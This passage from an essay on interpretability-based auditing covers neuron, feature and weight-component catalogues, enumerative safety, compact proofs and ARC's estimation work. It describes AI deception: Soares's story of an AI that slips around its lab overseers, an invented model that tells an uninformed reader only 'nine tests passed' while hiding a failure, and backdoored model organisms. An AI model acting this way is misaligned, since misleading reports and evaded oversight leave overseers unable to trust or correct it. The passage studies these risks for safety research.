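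The sparsity penalty helps explain why. Suppose a model represents "blue" and "square" as two directions of length 1 at right angles. A dictionary with one entry for each needs both to reconstruct a blue square, with a penalty of 2λ. The sum of the two directions has length √2, so a single "blue square" entry pointing along it gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the combined entry whenever the dictionary has room for it. With ten colours and ten shapes, combining them increases the number of entries from 20 to 100. The auditor would prefer the 20 separate entries, which also cover combinations absent from the dictionary's training data.

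Chanin and colleagues described a related problem, feature absorption, in which a general entry stays inactive because a more specific one already covers part of what it represents. An entry for words beginning with S might not respond to "snake" if the entry for snakes already includes the initial letter. Similarly, an entry that seems to detect deception in general could miss one particular kind of lie.

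Learned features also vary between training runs. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) trained pairs of transcoders, which are dictionaries trained to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. The two transcoders in each pair differed only in their random starting values. About 9,800 features appeared in both when each transcoder had 32,000 entries, and only 22,000 did when each had a million. The layer has 20,480 neurons if the positive and negative sides of each are counted separately.

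The similarity between the last two numbers is partly a coincidence, but for most dictionary sizes the majority of the recurring features did closely match single neurons. Features that didn't match a neuron also did little to reproduce how the layer responds to small changes in its input. Much of what these dictionaries reliably find therefore seems to have been visible already in single neurons. Two-word phrases are one exception. For 76% of the phrases tested, the text that most activated the best dictionary feature contained the phrase, compared with almost none for neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski aren't sure to what extent the model itself represents such features.

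A sensible description also doesn't prove that a feature is real. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Leask and colleagues still consider dictionaries useful if researchers choose the size to suit the task, but that doesn't help an auditor who wants one complete list of features. Google DeepMind also reported disappointing results when it tried dictionaries on safety problems.

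### Weight components

Activations are the results of a computation, and the weights are what carries it out. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore divided up the weights. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), works as follows:

1. Write each weight matrix W as a sum of very simple matrices plus a remainder, W = Σ u꜀v꜀ᵀ + Δ. Each term in the sum, called a subcomponent, measures how far the incoming activation extends along the direction v꜀ and writes a proportional amount along u꜀.
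2. Train a second network to estimate how much each subcomponent matters on each token, as a number g꜀ from 0 (irrelevant) to 1 (essential).
3. Multiply each subcomponent by a number between g꜀ and 1, then run the altered model. Essential subcomponents stay fully on, while irrelevant ones can take any value from off to on.
4. Choose some of these numbers at random and others by searching for the values that change the model's output most. Penalise any change in the output.
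5. Add penalties for calling many subcomponents important, for subcomponents that matter on many tokens, and for a large remainder. Adjust the subcomponents and the estimates to reduce the total.

The search in step 4 catches errors that a simpler test would miss. Suppose part A raises a logit by 3 and part B lowers it by 3. Removing both changes nothing, so switching off all the supposedly irrelevant parts together would not reveal that they matter. Removing only one of them shifts the logit by 3, so VPD has to treat both as important.

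Bushnaq and colleagues argue that this requirement should also prevent feature splitting. If VPD divided a car detector into one part for red cars and one for blue cars, turning the blue-car part on or off would have to make no difference when the model processes text about a red car. The blue-car part therefore couldn't be a second copy of a general car detector.

The researchers applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, about half the size of GPT-2 small. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents, but only about 10,000 were used, with an average of 205 active per token. The limit they set therefore didn't determine the final number, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a countable list of primitives. Many subcomponents responded to recognisable kinds of text. Using what they had learned, the researchers also edited by hand how the model predicts words about emotions.

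Unlike MLP neurons and transcoders, VPD also covers attention. Its attention subcomponents typically spanned several heads, including a group that carried information from the previous token. Whole attention heads provided some of the best evidence for primitives in GPT-2 Medium, but these results suggest that a head may be the wrong unit.

The decomposition is still a rough copy of the model. With every subcomponent on and the remainder left out, it predicted text as well as the original had after 82% of its training. That figure fell to 27% when the irrelevant subcomponents were switched partly off at random, and to between 8% and 12% when only the important ones were on. A longer search found combinations of the "irrelevant" subcomponents that made the output useless. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should withstand every such search, but an auditor could not safely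 ignore a subcomponent just because VPD had marked it irrelevant.

VPD can also miss redundant parts. If either of two parts is enough to produce a behaviour, VPD needs to mark only one as important, and its penalties discourage marking both. The backup heads in GPT-2 small are redundant parts that could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Neurons

The architecture fixes how many neurons a model has, and everyone who opens the weights gets the same list. The usual objection to neurons is that nobody can describe them. When Anthropic rated the neurons of a small model in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. In the same year, OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons it studied, even by its most generous measure.

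In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at Goodfire, reached a very different conclusion in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The essay counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activation as separate "poles". It estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. It reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters.

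The essay attributes many apparently mixed neurons to what it calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron's function extends step by step to related cases. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it had two unrelated functions.

Cammarata says the estimates are preliminary and depend on what counts as one job and on which activations are weak enough to ignore. A neuron for the Titanic, for instance, also responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines. The 90% figure therefore supports the claim that most neurons are not arbitrary mixtures more strongly than the claim that each has a single precise meaning.

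#### Testing the descriptions

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper published in November, reported more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Goodfire's finding that removing the weakest 92.2% of activations raises the loss by 2.9% comes from this paper and covers only the neurons in the experts that the router chose.

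Tigges and colleagues also traced what activates a neuron and what later parts of the model do with its output. They grouped these uses into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- A second model used the description to judge whether the neuron would fire in a given passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
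- A model used the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token. Putting these predictions in place of the real activations repaired 73% of the damage from disabling the neuron, as a share of the most that could be repaired.
- A model used the description to write new text, which activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

The last two tests are more convincing. Even a vague description such as "about American states" would separate passages about Colorado from most random text, while predicting activations well enough to replace them requires much more detail. However, all three tests mainly concern a neuron's strongest activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their strongest activations, but clearly harder across their full range. Some neurons also have rare modes,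 which are what an auditor most needs to know about. For example, one neuron for Colorado occasionally responds to tornadoes.

#### What neurons write

A neuron's output may be easier to describe than its triggers. Whenever a neuron is active, it adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that fires on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on one about who wrote the fourth Gospel (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a post on Anthropic's alignment blog). The two prompts have little in common, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. An existing automatic description, based on what activates the neuron, doesn't mention the name.

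Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Both results make neurons more plausible as entries in a catalogue. Facts were harder to locate, because making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

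#### Fine-tuning and audits

Developers fine-tune a model before releasing it, and often afterwards. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had rather than giving them new ones. An auditor could then describe the neurons once and look for changes in how strongly the model uses them, without rewriting the catalogue each time.

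Shone and Dunlap based audits on this idea, comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. They used three kinds of model organism, which had backdoors, showed emergent misalignment or had undergone subliminal learning. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly more generally. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though that output seems unrelated to the trait. In these tests, comparing the neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour, and some of the methods worked from the weights alone.

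This is more encouraging than AuditBench, where white-box tools did worse than the best black-box tool, but the two are hard to compare. Shone and Dunlap's auditor could compare the model with the original. An outside auditor may see only the finished model. Even with both versions, a comparison might not reveal a disposition that arose during the original training, because both would have it.

Shone and Dunlap also examined models trained to "unlearn" knowledge useful for cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A black-box test could easily miss the difference, because the model would answer badly either way. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches did, but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

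### Objections to the neuron results

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons a model has to keep on each token to stop its loss from rising by more than 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but more neurons in total.

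| Family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. Larger models are therefore sparser, as Goodfire's account suggests, but an auditor would have more neurons to read for every token. That number still grows more slowly than the parameter count, which is 100 times as high in the largest Gemma 3 as in the smallest.

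The study also questions the headline figure for Goodfire's model. One expert in each layer processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. When that expert's neurons are included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%. If all the active neurons are ranked together, the model needs 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. Grouping the tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. The author has not yet run this check on Goodfire's model.

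A 2.9% rise in loss may also reflect a large drop in ability. In Bushnaq and colleagues' small model, a rise of about 5% was equivalent to losing almost three quarters of the training, though the relationship will differ in other models.

Well-known researchers also criticised Cammarata's essay. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises their comments from an article in *MIT Technology Review*. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay amounts to little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on AI alignment theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture much. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far, and that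 it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Potts's first criticism is somewhat weaker now, because the work by Tigges and colleagues and the two posts by Shone and Dunlap appeared after he made it. His second still holds, because none of this work explains how a large model completes a difficult task. Nobody outside the leading companies knows whether these techniques work on models with unpublished designs, as testingthewaters notes. In a looped transformer, for example, the same neuron would run several times on each token and might need a separate description for each pass.

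### The dispute over superposition

If MLP layers store features in overlapping combinations of neurons, a list of neurons will leave features out, even if it describes each neuron well. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders largely because they believed MLP layers store features this way.

Cammarata argues that they misread the evidence. In the best-known example, from the early image-recognition model InceptionV1, a car feature seemed to spread across several neurons for dogs. Cammarata, who helped to find it, now says that no later part of the network uses that combination, and knows of no other published circuit like it. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were in a version with modern improvements to the architecture and the same size and training data.

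A more direct test is to vary the network's size. If networks mix unrelated concepts in single neurons because they have too few neurons, smaller networks should do so more. Cammarata trained versions of the improved model across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smaller ones covered broader concepts, such as all cars instead of particular kinds of car. This is good evidence against superposition in that network, although it relies on judgements of what counts as a single concept. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an even older image model, neurons gave less complete and less interpretable explanations than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. That result could reflect the same flaws in early architectures.

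Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position between the two sides. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. One of the arguments uses VPD, which Linsefors helped to develop. The 67-million-parameter model has 12,288 MLP neurons, and VPD found fewer MLP subcomponents in use than there are neurons. If the neurons stored many extra features, one would expect more subcomponents than neurons. This is weak evidence, because the decomposition reproduces the model so roughly that it may have missed some mechanisms.

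Other results suggest that some neurons do carry mixed meanings. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that Gemma 3 4B activates three neurons, each with several meanings, when it translates the Russian word for "red". A transcoder combined neurons like these into a clean feature for red. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes language models in which only a few MLP neurons can be active at once. Their neurons are much easier to interpret, and the paper uses them to trace how compression makes neurons respond to several things.

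A model can also store more facts than it has neurons without using the same neuron for unrelated concepts. It could represent a fact by a group of neurons for related broad concepts, much as Shone and Dunlap found, and a thousand such neurons form about 166 million different groups of three. An auditor could then interpret every neuron without learning which facts the model knows.

### From a readable unit to an explained computation

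Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% differ so much partly because Cammarata's figure is the share of poles with a recognisable job, while Hilton's is a rough guess at how much of the model's workings anyone understands. Both could be right, just as someone could know nearly every word in a legal contract and still not know what it requires.

One neuron illustrates the difference. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) studies small models in which most weights are zero. One neuron is most active on words such as "announced", "whispered" and "said", and strongly negative on "is" and "are", so an automatic tool would label it a speech-verb detector. The paper goes through the neuron's weights one by one to work out how it detects these verbs. This is practical only because few weights are non-zero. Even in a small ordinary model such as Bushnaq and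 colleagues', each neuron has 768 incoming weights.

Even a complete account of one neuron wouldn't explain an answer that depends on many neurons together, as arithmetic answers do in Llama 3 8B. To predict when the model will make a mistake, an auditor has to add up the neurons' effects, and a list of descriptions doesn't include how strong each effect is.

Researchers can trace some of these combinations. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neuron circuits can be as sparse as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features, although they do not recur reliably across examples of a task. An auditor can therefore use neurons to investigate a particular answer without first training a dictionary, but must again explain one behaviour at a time.

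### What an auditor would have to read

The candidates differ greatly in how much reading they require. The table uses the largest suitable example for each candidate. These examples use different models and measures of accuracy, so the numbers show only the rough scale of the work.

| Unit | Example | Entries in the catalogue | Entries in use on one token | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
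| Learned features | Claude 3 Sonnet, one point in the model | Up to 34 million | Fewer than 300 | Up to 35% of the variance at that point, and the rest of the model |
| Weight subcomponents | Four-layer model with 67 million parameters | About 10,000 | 205 | Most of the benefit of training, if only the important ones are on |
| Neurons | Gemma 3 27B | About 1.3 million, or 2.7 million poles | About 286,000 | Attention, and the accuracy lost when loss rises by 2.9% |

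At ten words each, descriptions of the neurons that Gemma 3 27B needs for a single token would run to almost three million words. That is too much for a person to read, although AI agents could search it. If 2–4% of the model's poles were as hard to understand as those in Qwen3-32B, about 53,000 to 107,000 poles would have no reliable description, and an auditor would have no grounds to assume they were harmless.

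Weight subcomponents would be much quicker to read and include attention, but nobody has shown that VPD works on a model anywhere near the size of those that need auditing. Learned features are also few per token, but the list of features depends on the dictionary's size and on the random values at the start of training. Neurons are the only one of the three with a fixed list that an auditor could start using on a large model today. They seem most useful as an index for finding parts of the model to examine more closely, especially when the auditor can compare the model with an earlier version.

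## Whether safe parts make a safe whole

Suppose researchers solved the problem of units and gave an auditor an accurate description of every primitive in a model. The auditor reads all the descriptions and finds nothing dangerous. Whether the model is safe still depends on how the primitives behave together.

### Enumerative safety

Enumerative safety is the plan to show that a model is safe by listing all its features and checking that none is dangerous. The idea comes from *Toy Models of Superposition*, in which Elhage and colleagues looked for a way to be confident that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate anyone. An auditor with a complete list of features could make claims about every feature in the model, while testing supports claims only about the inputs tried. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) explains that such claims would be valuable because safety depends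 on the worst case, including on unfamiliar data, whereas machine learning normally deals with average performance on familiar data. Olah calls the idea vague and highly speculative.

The simplest version of the argument has four premises:

1. The catalogue contains every feature the model can use.
2. Each description is accurate on all inputs, including unusual ones.
3. The auditor can tell from a description whether a feature is dangerous.
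4. A model can behave dangerously only if it has a dangerous feature.

A perfect catalogue would satisfy the first two premises. Elhage and colleagues themselves saw a problem with the third, because even a harmless model has to represent deception. They suggested the subtler claim that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits. To check this, the auditor needs to know how the features connect. Even then, the auditor looks for trouble only where a deception feature is involved, so the fourth premise still matters.

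### Deception without a deceptive part

Soares (2023) argues in *Deep Deceptiveness* that deception does not have to come from a deceptive part. If deceiving people would help an AI reach its goals, that is a fact about the world, and an AI that is good at finding and using helpful facts will tend to use it, even if none of its methods looks deceptive.

Soares illustrates this with a story. Developers have trained an AI to shut down any thought that leads towards deception. The AI sends instructions to a biology lab and notices that long instructions cause long delays. The delays occur while people review the instructions, but the AI can't think about that, because such thoughts are a step towards deception. When its reasoning keeps stalling, it translates the problem into an abstract graph and searches for a solution there, a technique that has worked on other problems. The solution it finds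 is to wait for a particular weekday and send a dozen or so short requests first. The AI has found a way around its overseers without thinking about deceiving them. Its internal safeguards had never needed to work on graphs, and extending them to graphs might have damaged its ability to play strategy games.

Soares calls the story fanciful and expects real AI systems to think in stranger ways. Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), who commented on a draft, wondered why the AI would use graphs before trying something more mundane. But the argument doesn't depend on graphs. Developers can train an AI to avoid obvious deception without making it much less capable, whereas training it not to think about problems in new ways would severely limit what it can do. Soares sees two solutions. Developers could build an AI that never benefits from deception, or they could understand its thinking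 well enough to notice when harmless patterns combine in a deceptive way.

Much simpler systems have misled their overseers without intending to. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to remove mutations that made self-copying programs copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted the fast ones. The programs evolved to recognise the test environment and stop copying themselves there. *Thoughts on solving deep deception* describes the deception as a property of the environment and its overseer more than of the programs. But anyone who read the programs' code could have found the part that responded to the test. The case is therefore stronger evidence against relying on behavioural tests than against cataloguing parts.

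A smaller, invented example shows how the fourth premise can fail. Suppose a model writes reports using three operations:

- K estimates what the reader already knows.
- R predicts how much the reader will approve of a text, given what they know.
- S selects the text with the highest predicted approval.

In symbols, the model writes the text t that maximises R(t, K(reader)). Each operation is useful and harmless in itself, and a good teacher does something similar when choosing an explanation. Now suppose the model has run ten tests on a piece of software, and one failed. It considers two reports, with these predicted approval scores out of 10:

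| Report | Reader has seen the test results | Reader has not seen them |
|---|---|---|
| "Nine tests passed and one failed." | 6 | 6 |
| "Nine tests passed." | 3 | 9 |

The model is open with the first reader but misleads the second. "Nine tests passed" is true, so a detector for false statements would not flag it. The model uses the same three operations in both cases, and only its estimate of what the reader knows differs.

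The connections between K, R and S do reveal the problem. Information about the failed test affects the model's choice only through the reader's predicted approval. If S also gave weight to how accurate the reader's beliefs would be afterwards, the model could choose the full report. An auditor would miss this by reading only the descriptions of the three parts, but might notice it by also studying how they fit together.

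### Safety as a property of systems

Engineers have seen the same problem in machines whose parts all worked as designed. Nancy Leveson of MIT argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is a property of systems, not of their components. Examining one valve can't show whether a chemical plant is safe, because the plant's safety depends on what the valve is connected to and how people operate it.

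One of Leveson's examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that the sensors in its legs produced a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, as engineers knew such sensors could. The software treated the signal as a touchdown and switched off the engines while the lander was still about 40 metres up. The legs and the software each did what their specifications required, but the specifications did not account for how the two would interact.

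Leveson's remedy is to start with the accidents engineers want to prevent and work out which interactions could cause them. For a language model, an auditor would ask how a misleading report could reach a user and then trace the parts involved. This avoids checking every combination of parts, but the auditor has to name the danger in advance.

Checking every combination would take an auditor a very long time. A catalogue of 1,000 primitives has 499,500 pairs and 166,167,000 groups of three, which is how many operations the report-writing example combines. At one minute per group, checking the groups of three would take 316 years nonstop. Bushnaq and colleagues found about 10,000 weight subcomponents in a very small language model, which gives almost 167 billion groups of three. These figures understate the work because they count each group once, and the same three parts can be safe or unsafe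 depending on how they connect.

### How many combinations have to be checked

The small number of subcomponents active on each token doesn't establish the usual reply that most combinations never occur. Only about 205 of the 10,000 subcomponents were active on an average token, so most groups of three are absent at any given moment. But if every subcomponent were active equally often and independently of the others, any particular group of three would appear about once every 116,000 tokens, and a million tokens of ordinary text would contain almost all of them.

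The parts of a real model are not independent. For example, a part for chess openings should rarely be active at the same time as one for tax law. Many combinations may therefore be extremely rare in practice, but an auditor who skipped them would again be assuming that the test prompts resemble the prompts that matter.

Studying the connections is more promising, because the weights that determine them are fixed. Olah adds that features often form families whose members differ in one respect, such as the language of a word, and that the connections between families can follow the same pattern. If 1,000 primitives formed 50 families of 20, the auditor would have 1,275 relationships to study (1,225 between families and 50 within them) instead of 499,500 pairs. But most of Olah's examples come from image-recognition models, and superposition has made similar structure harder to find in language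 models.

The weights alone also don't determine every connection. The tokens an attention head connects depend on the prompt, and a model that writes out its reasoning can use its own earlier text as input. Two parts with no direct connection can then affect each other through a sentence the model wrote several steps earlier. The AI in Soares's story combines its techniques over many such steps.

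A third reply is that if the model is nearly decomposable, an auditor can add up the parts' separate effects and ignore their weak interactions. How weak the interactions must be depends on how many there are. The 205 active subcomponents form 20,910 pairs. Suppose each pair's interaction changes a logit by 0.01, up or down. If all the changes had the same sign, they would add up to 209, far more than the average logit difference of 3.56 in the task that Wang and colleagues studied. If the signs were random, most of the changes would cancel and the total would typically be about 1.4. An auditor who wants a guarantee has to allow for all the changes having the same sign unless there is a reason to rule that out.

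### Compact proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to turn an understanding of a model's parts into a guarantee about the whole. They trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model had one layer, with one attention head and no MLP. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

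In these models, the head attends more to larger numbers, with each increase of one multiplying the attention by about 3.4, and copies whatever it attends to. The researchers used this to prove lower bounds on accuracy. Each proof combines a computation on the model's weights, which produces a number b, with a mathematical argument that b never exceeds the model's true accuracy. A proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in its computation.

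The longest proof runs the model on every input and uses no understanding of how the model works. A much shorter one uses the fact that the model's output is a sum of separate paths, one through the attention head and one around it. Gross and colleagues showed that the model must be right on an input if it is right on certain simpler inputs with at most three different numbers. To cover 60, 12, 9, 5, for example, they check inputs such as 60, 12, 12, 5 and 60, 9, 9, 5. Many inputs share the same simpler ones, so there are far fewer cases to check.

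| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Unexplained dimensions | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 1.1 billion | 99.9% |
| Use the separate paths | 34 million | 16,000 | 95.3% |
| Also use how the head works | 2 million | 8,000 | 70.2% |
| Same, without a trick for combining the parts | 2 million | 8,000 | 34.9% |

"Unexplained dimensions" are the numbers still needed to describe the model fully if the explanation is correct. Proofs that use more understanding leave fewer of them and are shorter, but they give weaker guarantees, because the explanation is only approximately true and the proof has to assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. Wang and colleagues used average values for the heads outside their circuit, but a proof has to use the values that would most reduce the model's performance.

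The trick in the last two rows shows why checking parts separately can give too low a guarantee. Suppose one part contributes 10 to the right answer when the largest number is even and 0 when it is odd, and another part does the reverse. Together they always contribute 10. Adding the worst case for each part gives 0, because it treats the same number as odd for one part and even for the other. Gross and colleagues avoided much of this error by moving the predictable portion of one contribution into the other before looking for the worst case. This doubled the guaranteed accuracy with about the same amount of arithmetic.

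Small errors were harder to control. How much the head attends to each number depends on a product of several weight matrices. One pattern in this product, the preference for larger numbers, is about 620 times as strong as the next, so replacing the product with this pattern introduces only a small error. But when the researchers simplified the individual matrices and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, they overestimated the error by orders of magnitude, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect there is often no short, human-readable reason why small errors fail to build up across a network. If so, proving such guarantees could be a serious problem for models with a hundred layers.

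Compact proofs need near-decomposability because they reduce computation by handling parts of the model separately. They don't need the model to reuse parts across tasks, and these models had only one task. The proofs also need a precise definition of success. Success is easy to define when the task is finding the largest of four numbers, but nobody has a formal definition of deception that covers everything an auditor would worry about. In AXRP's *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), a podcast interview, Gross discusses using such proofs to test whether interpretability works. For now, this use seems more realistic than certifying a frontier model.

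### Heuristic explanations

ARC funded the work on compact proofs but considers provable guarantees unworkable for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) argues that a proof has to rule out every way the parts might combine to break the guarantee, and that a lack of structure is notoriously hard to prove. Mathematicians believe, for example, that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimals of π, but nobody has proved it.

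ARC proposes assuming that there is no structure until someone points some out, and calls the result a heuristic explanation. In the example with 20,910 interactions, this means treating the signs as random, which gives an estimated total of about 1.4. If someone later shows that the interactions reinforce each other, the estimate has to change. When ARC applied this approach to the models that find the largest number, its estimates were much closer to the models' true accuracy than the proven bounds were.

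#### Structure with no short description

ARC measures how good an explanation is by adding up two kinds of surprise, in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

Its example is a circuit of logic gates with eight inputs that always outputs "true". Without an explanation, the output for each of the 256 possible inputs counts as 1 unexplained bit, for a total of 256 bits. A partial explanation is that the last gate is an "or" gate, which outputs "true" three quarters of the time on random inputs. Stating this takes 1 bit and reduces the total to about 107. The full explanation is that one half of the circuit computes the opposite of the other half, so one half always outputs "true". Describing this takes 23 bits and leaves nothing unexplained.

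Some behaviour has no such pattern. If a network has memorised a list of unrelated facts, the best explanation may be the list itself. ARC accepts a lookup table as an explanation when no other explanation has a lower total. It would accept one for 10,000 random numbers, but not for the machine that stores all 10,000 sums, because a much shorter explanation of that machine's answers exists.

#### Estimating rare disasters

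ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets the more concrete goal of estimating a network's average output at least as accurately as running it on random inputs would. This average could be the probability that the model does something catastrophic. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. Random tests are unlikely to reveal this change in behaviour.

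ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, not much longer than its list of weights, that makes such estimates possible. Given the explanation and enough time to run the network 1/ε² times, an algorithm should satisfy

(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × variance of the output

This is the expected error from averaging 1/ε² random runs. Because an explanation could simply state the answer, the full conjecture requires good estimates on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network. The algorithm must also work from the network's structure. If a hundred inputs all give the same answer, the algorithm may not assume that the next input will give a similar one unless the structure supports that assumption.

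The conjecture also covers behaviour that is partly random. Suppose a circuit has 100 input bits, but only the first ten affect its output. By chance, it outputs "true" for 49% of the 1,024 settings of those ten bits. The explanation states which ten bits matter, and the algorithm checks the 1,024 cases. If the algorithm has time to check only half of them, it assumes the rest split evenly. ARC therefore doesn't need everything in a network to have a short description, as long as the explanation separates what has structure from what has to be computed case by case.

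Estimating the probability of each part of a failure separately can take far fewer runs than measuring the whole failure directly. In one of ARC's examples, a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The combined probability is 10⁻¹⁸, which would take about 10¹⁸ random runs to measure, while estimating the three conditions separately takes about three million. Multiplying the three estimates gives the right answer only if the conditions are independent. If a single trigger causes all three, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher. An algorithm that assumed independence because nobody had found the trigger would badly underestimate the risk from the kind of backdoor an auditor fears.

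#### Results so far

In 2025, ARC reported success on several mathematical problems with random structure, and partial progress on a two-layer network in which only the second layer was trained. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) describes an algorithm that tracks averages, variances and correlations from layer to layer in networks with random weights, without running the network on any input. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the algorithm sometimes matched the accuracy of random sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It could also sometimes estimate a probability of 1/(100N) to within 30% with about as much arithmetic as N random runs, which would probably not produce the event even once.

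A network with random weights contains no backdoors or hidden goals, but training can create complicated relationships between neurons that the current algorithm ignores. ARC hopes to build up an explanation during training that identifies which of these relationships matter. Even tiny trained networks are hard to understand. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of trained models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, and the largest that ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has 32, according to 4o4-ai's summary.

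It is also unclear whether an explanation would include the parts that matter most for safety. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises the concern that a plan to misbehave later contributes nothing to a model's performance in training, so an explanation of that performance might leave the plan out. A researcher at ARC replied that ARC has much clearer answers to most such questions in 2026 than it did in 2025.

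In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director describes the programme as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which the director considers very likely. The second is that finding explanations is not much harder than training the network, which the director considers less likely than not. The director estimates about a 10% chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

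ARC's approach needs less compositionality than enumerative safety does. An explanation can be as long and unreadable as the network, because an algorithm will use it. It also doesn't have to consist of parts that the model reuses. But it must include all the important interactions, so that the rest can safely count as noise. A human auditor would have to trust the estimate without being able to follow the reasons for it.

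### Guarantees for limited sets of inputs

Some researchers would seek exact guarantees that hold on a precisely defined set of inputs, called a bounded domain, rather than guarantees for a whole model. For example, they might prove that a certain part of the model can't activate a particular feature on any input in the domain. Similarly, programmers can prove that particular routines in a web browser handle memory safely, even though nobody can prove that the browser will never crash.

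To obtain such a guarantee, researchers would replace part of the network with a simpler program and use software to check that the two agree on every input in the domain. Non-linear steps make this difficult. But in many kinds of component, fixing which branch each non-linear step takes leaves only additions and multiplications. The program can therefore be a set of simple cases, each with conditions for when it applies. If the program is wrong, an exhaustive check finds an input on which it fails. Current tools struggle with the standard form of attention, so developers might have to build transformers differently for this method to work.

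The proposal needs near-decomposability only within the domain, but even there, guarantees for separate parts don't combine automatically. If one part is safe for inputs between 0 and 10, an auditor also has to prove that the preceding part never outputs a value outside that range. The Mars Polar Lander lacked this kind of check between its legs and its software.

If a domain is very small, an auditor could run the model on every input. Proofs become useful when the domain is too large for that but still easy to define. Going from four numbers to ten in Gross and colleagues' task would multiply the possible inputs by almost 70 billion, but by their formula, the proof that uses the separate paths would need only about six times as much arithmetic. Lists of numbers are easy to define, but nobody knows how to write down the set of all conversations in which a model might have a reason to deceive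 someone.

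## Detecting deception without a full account of the model

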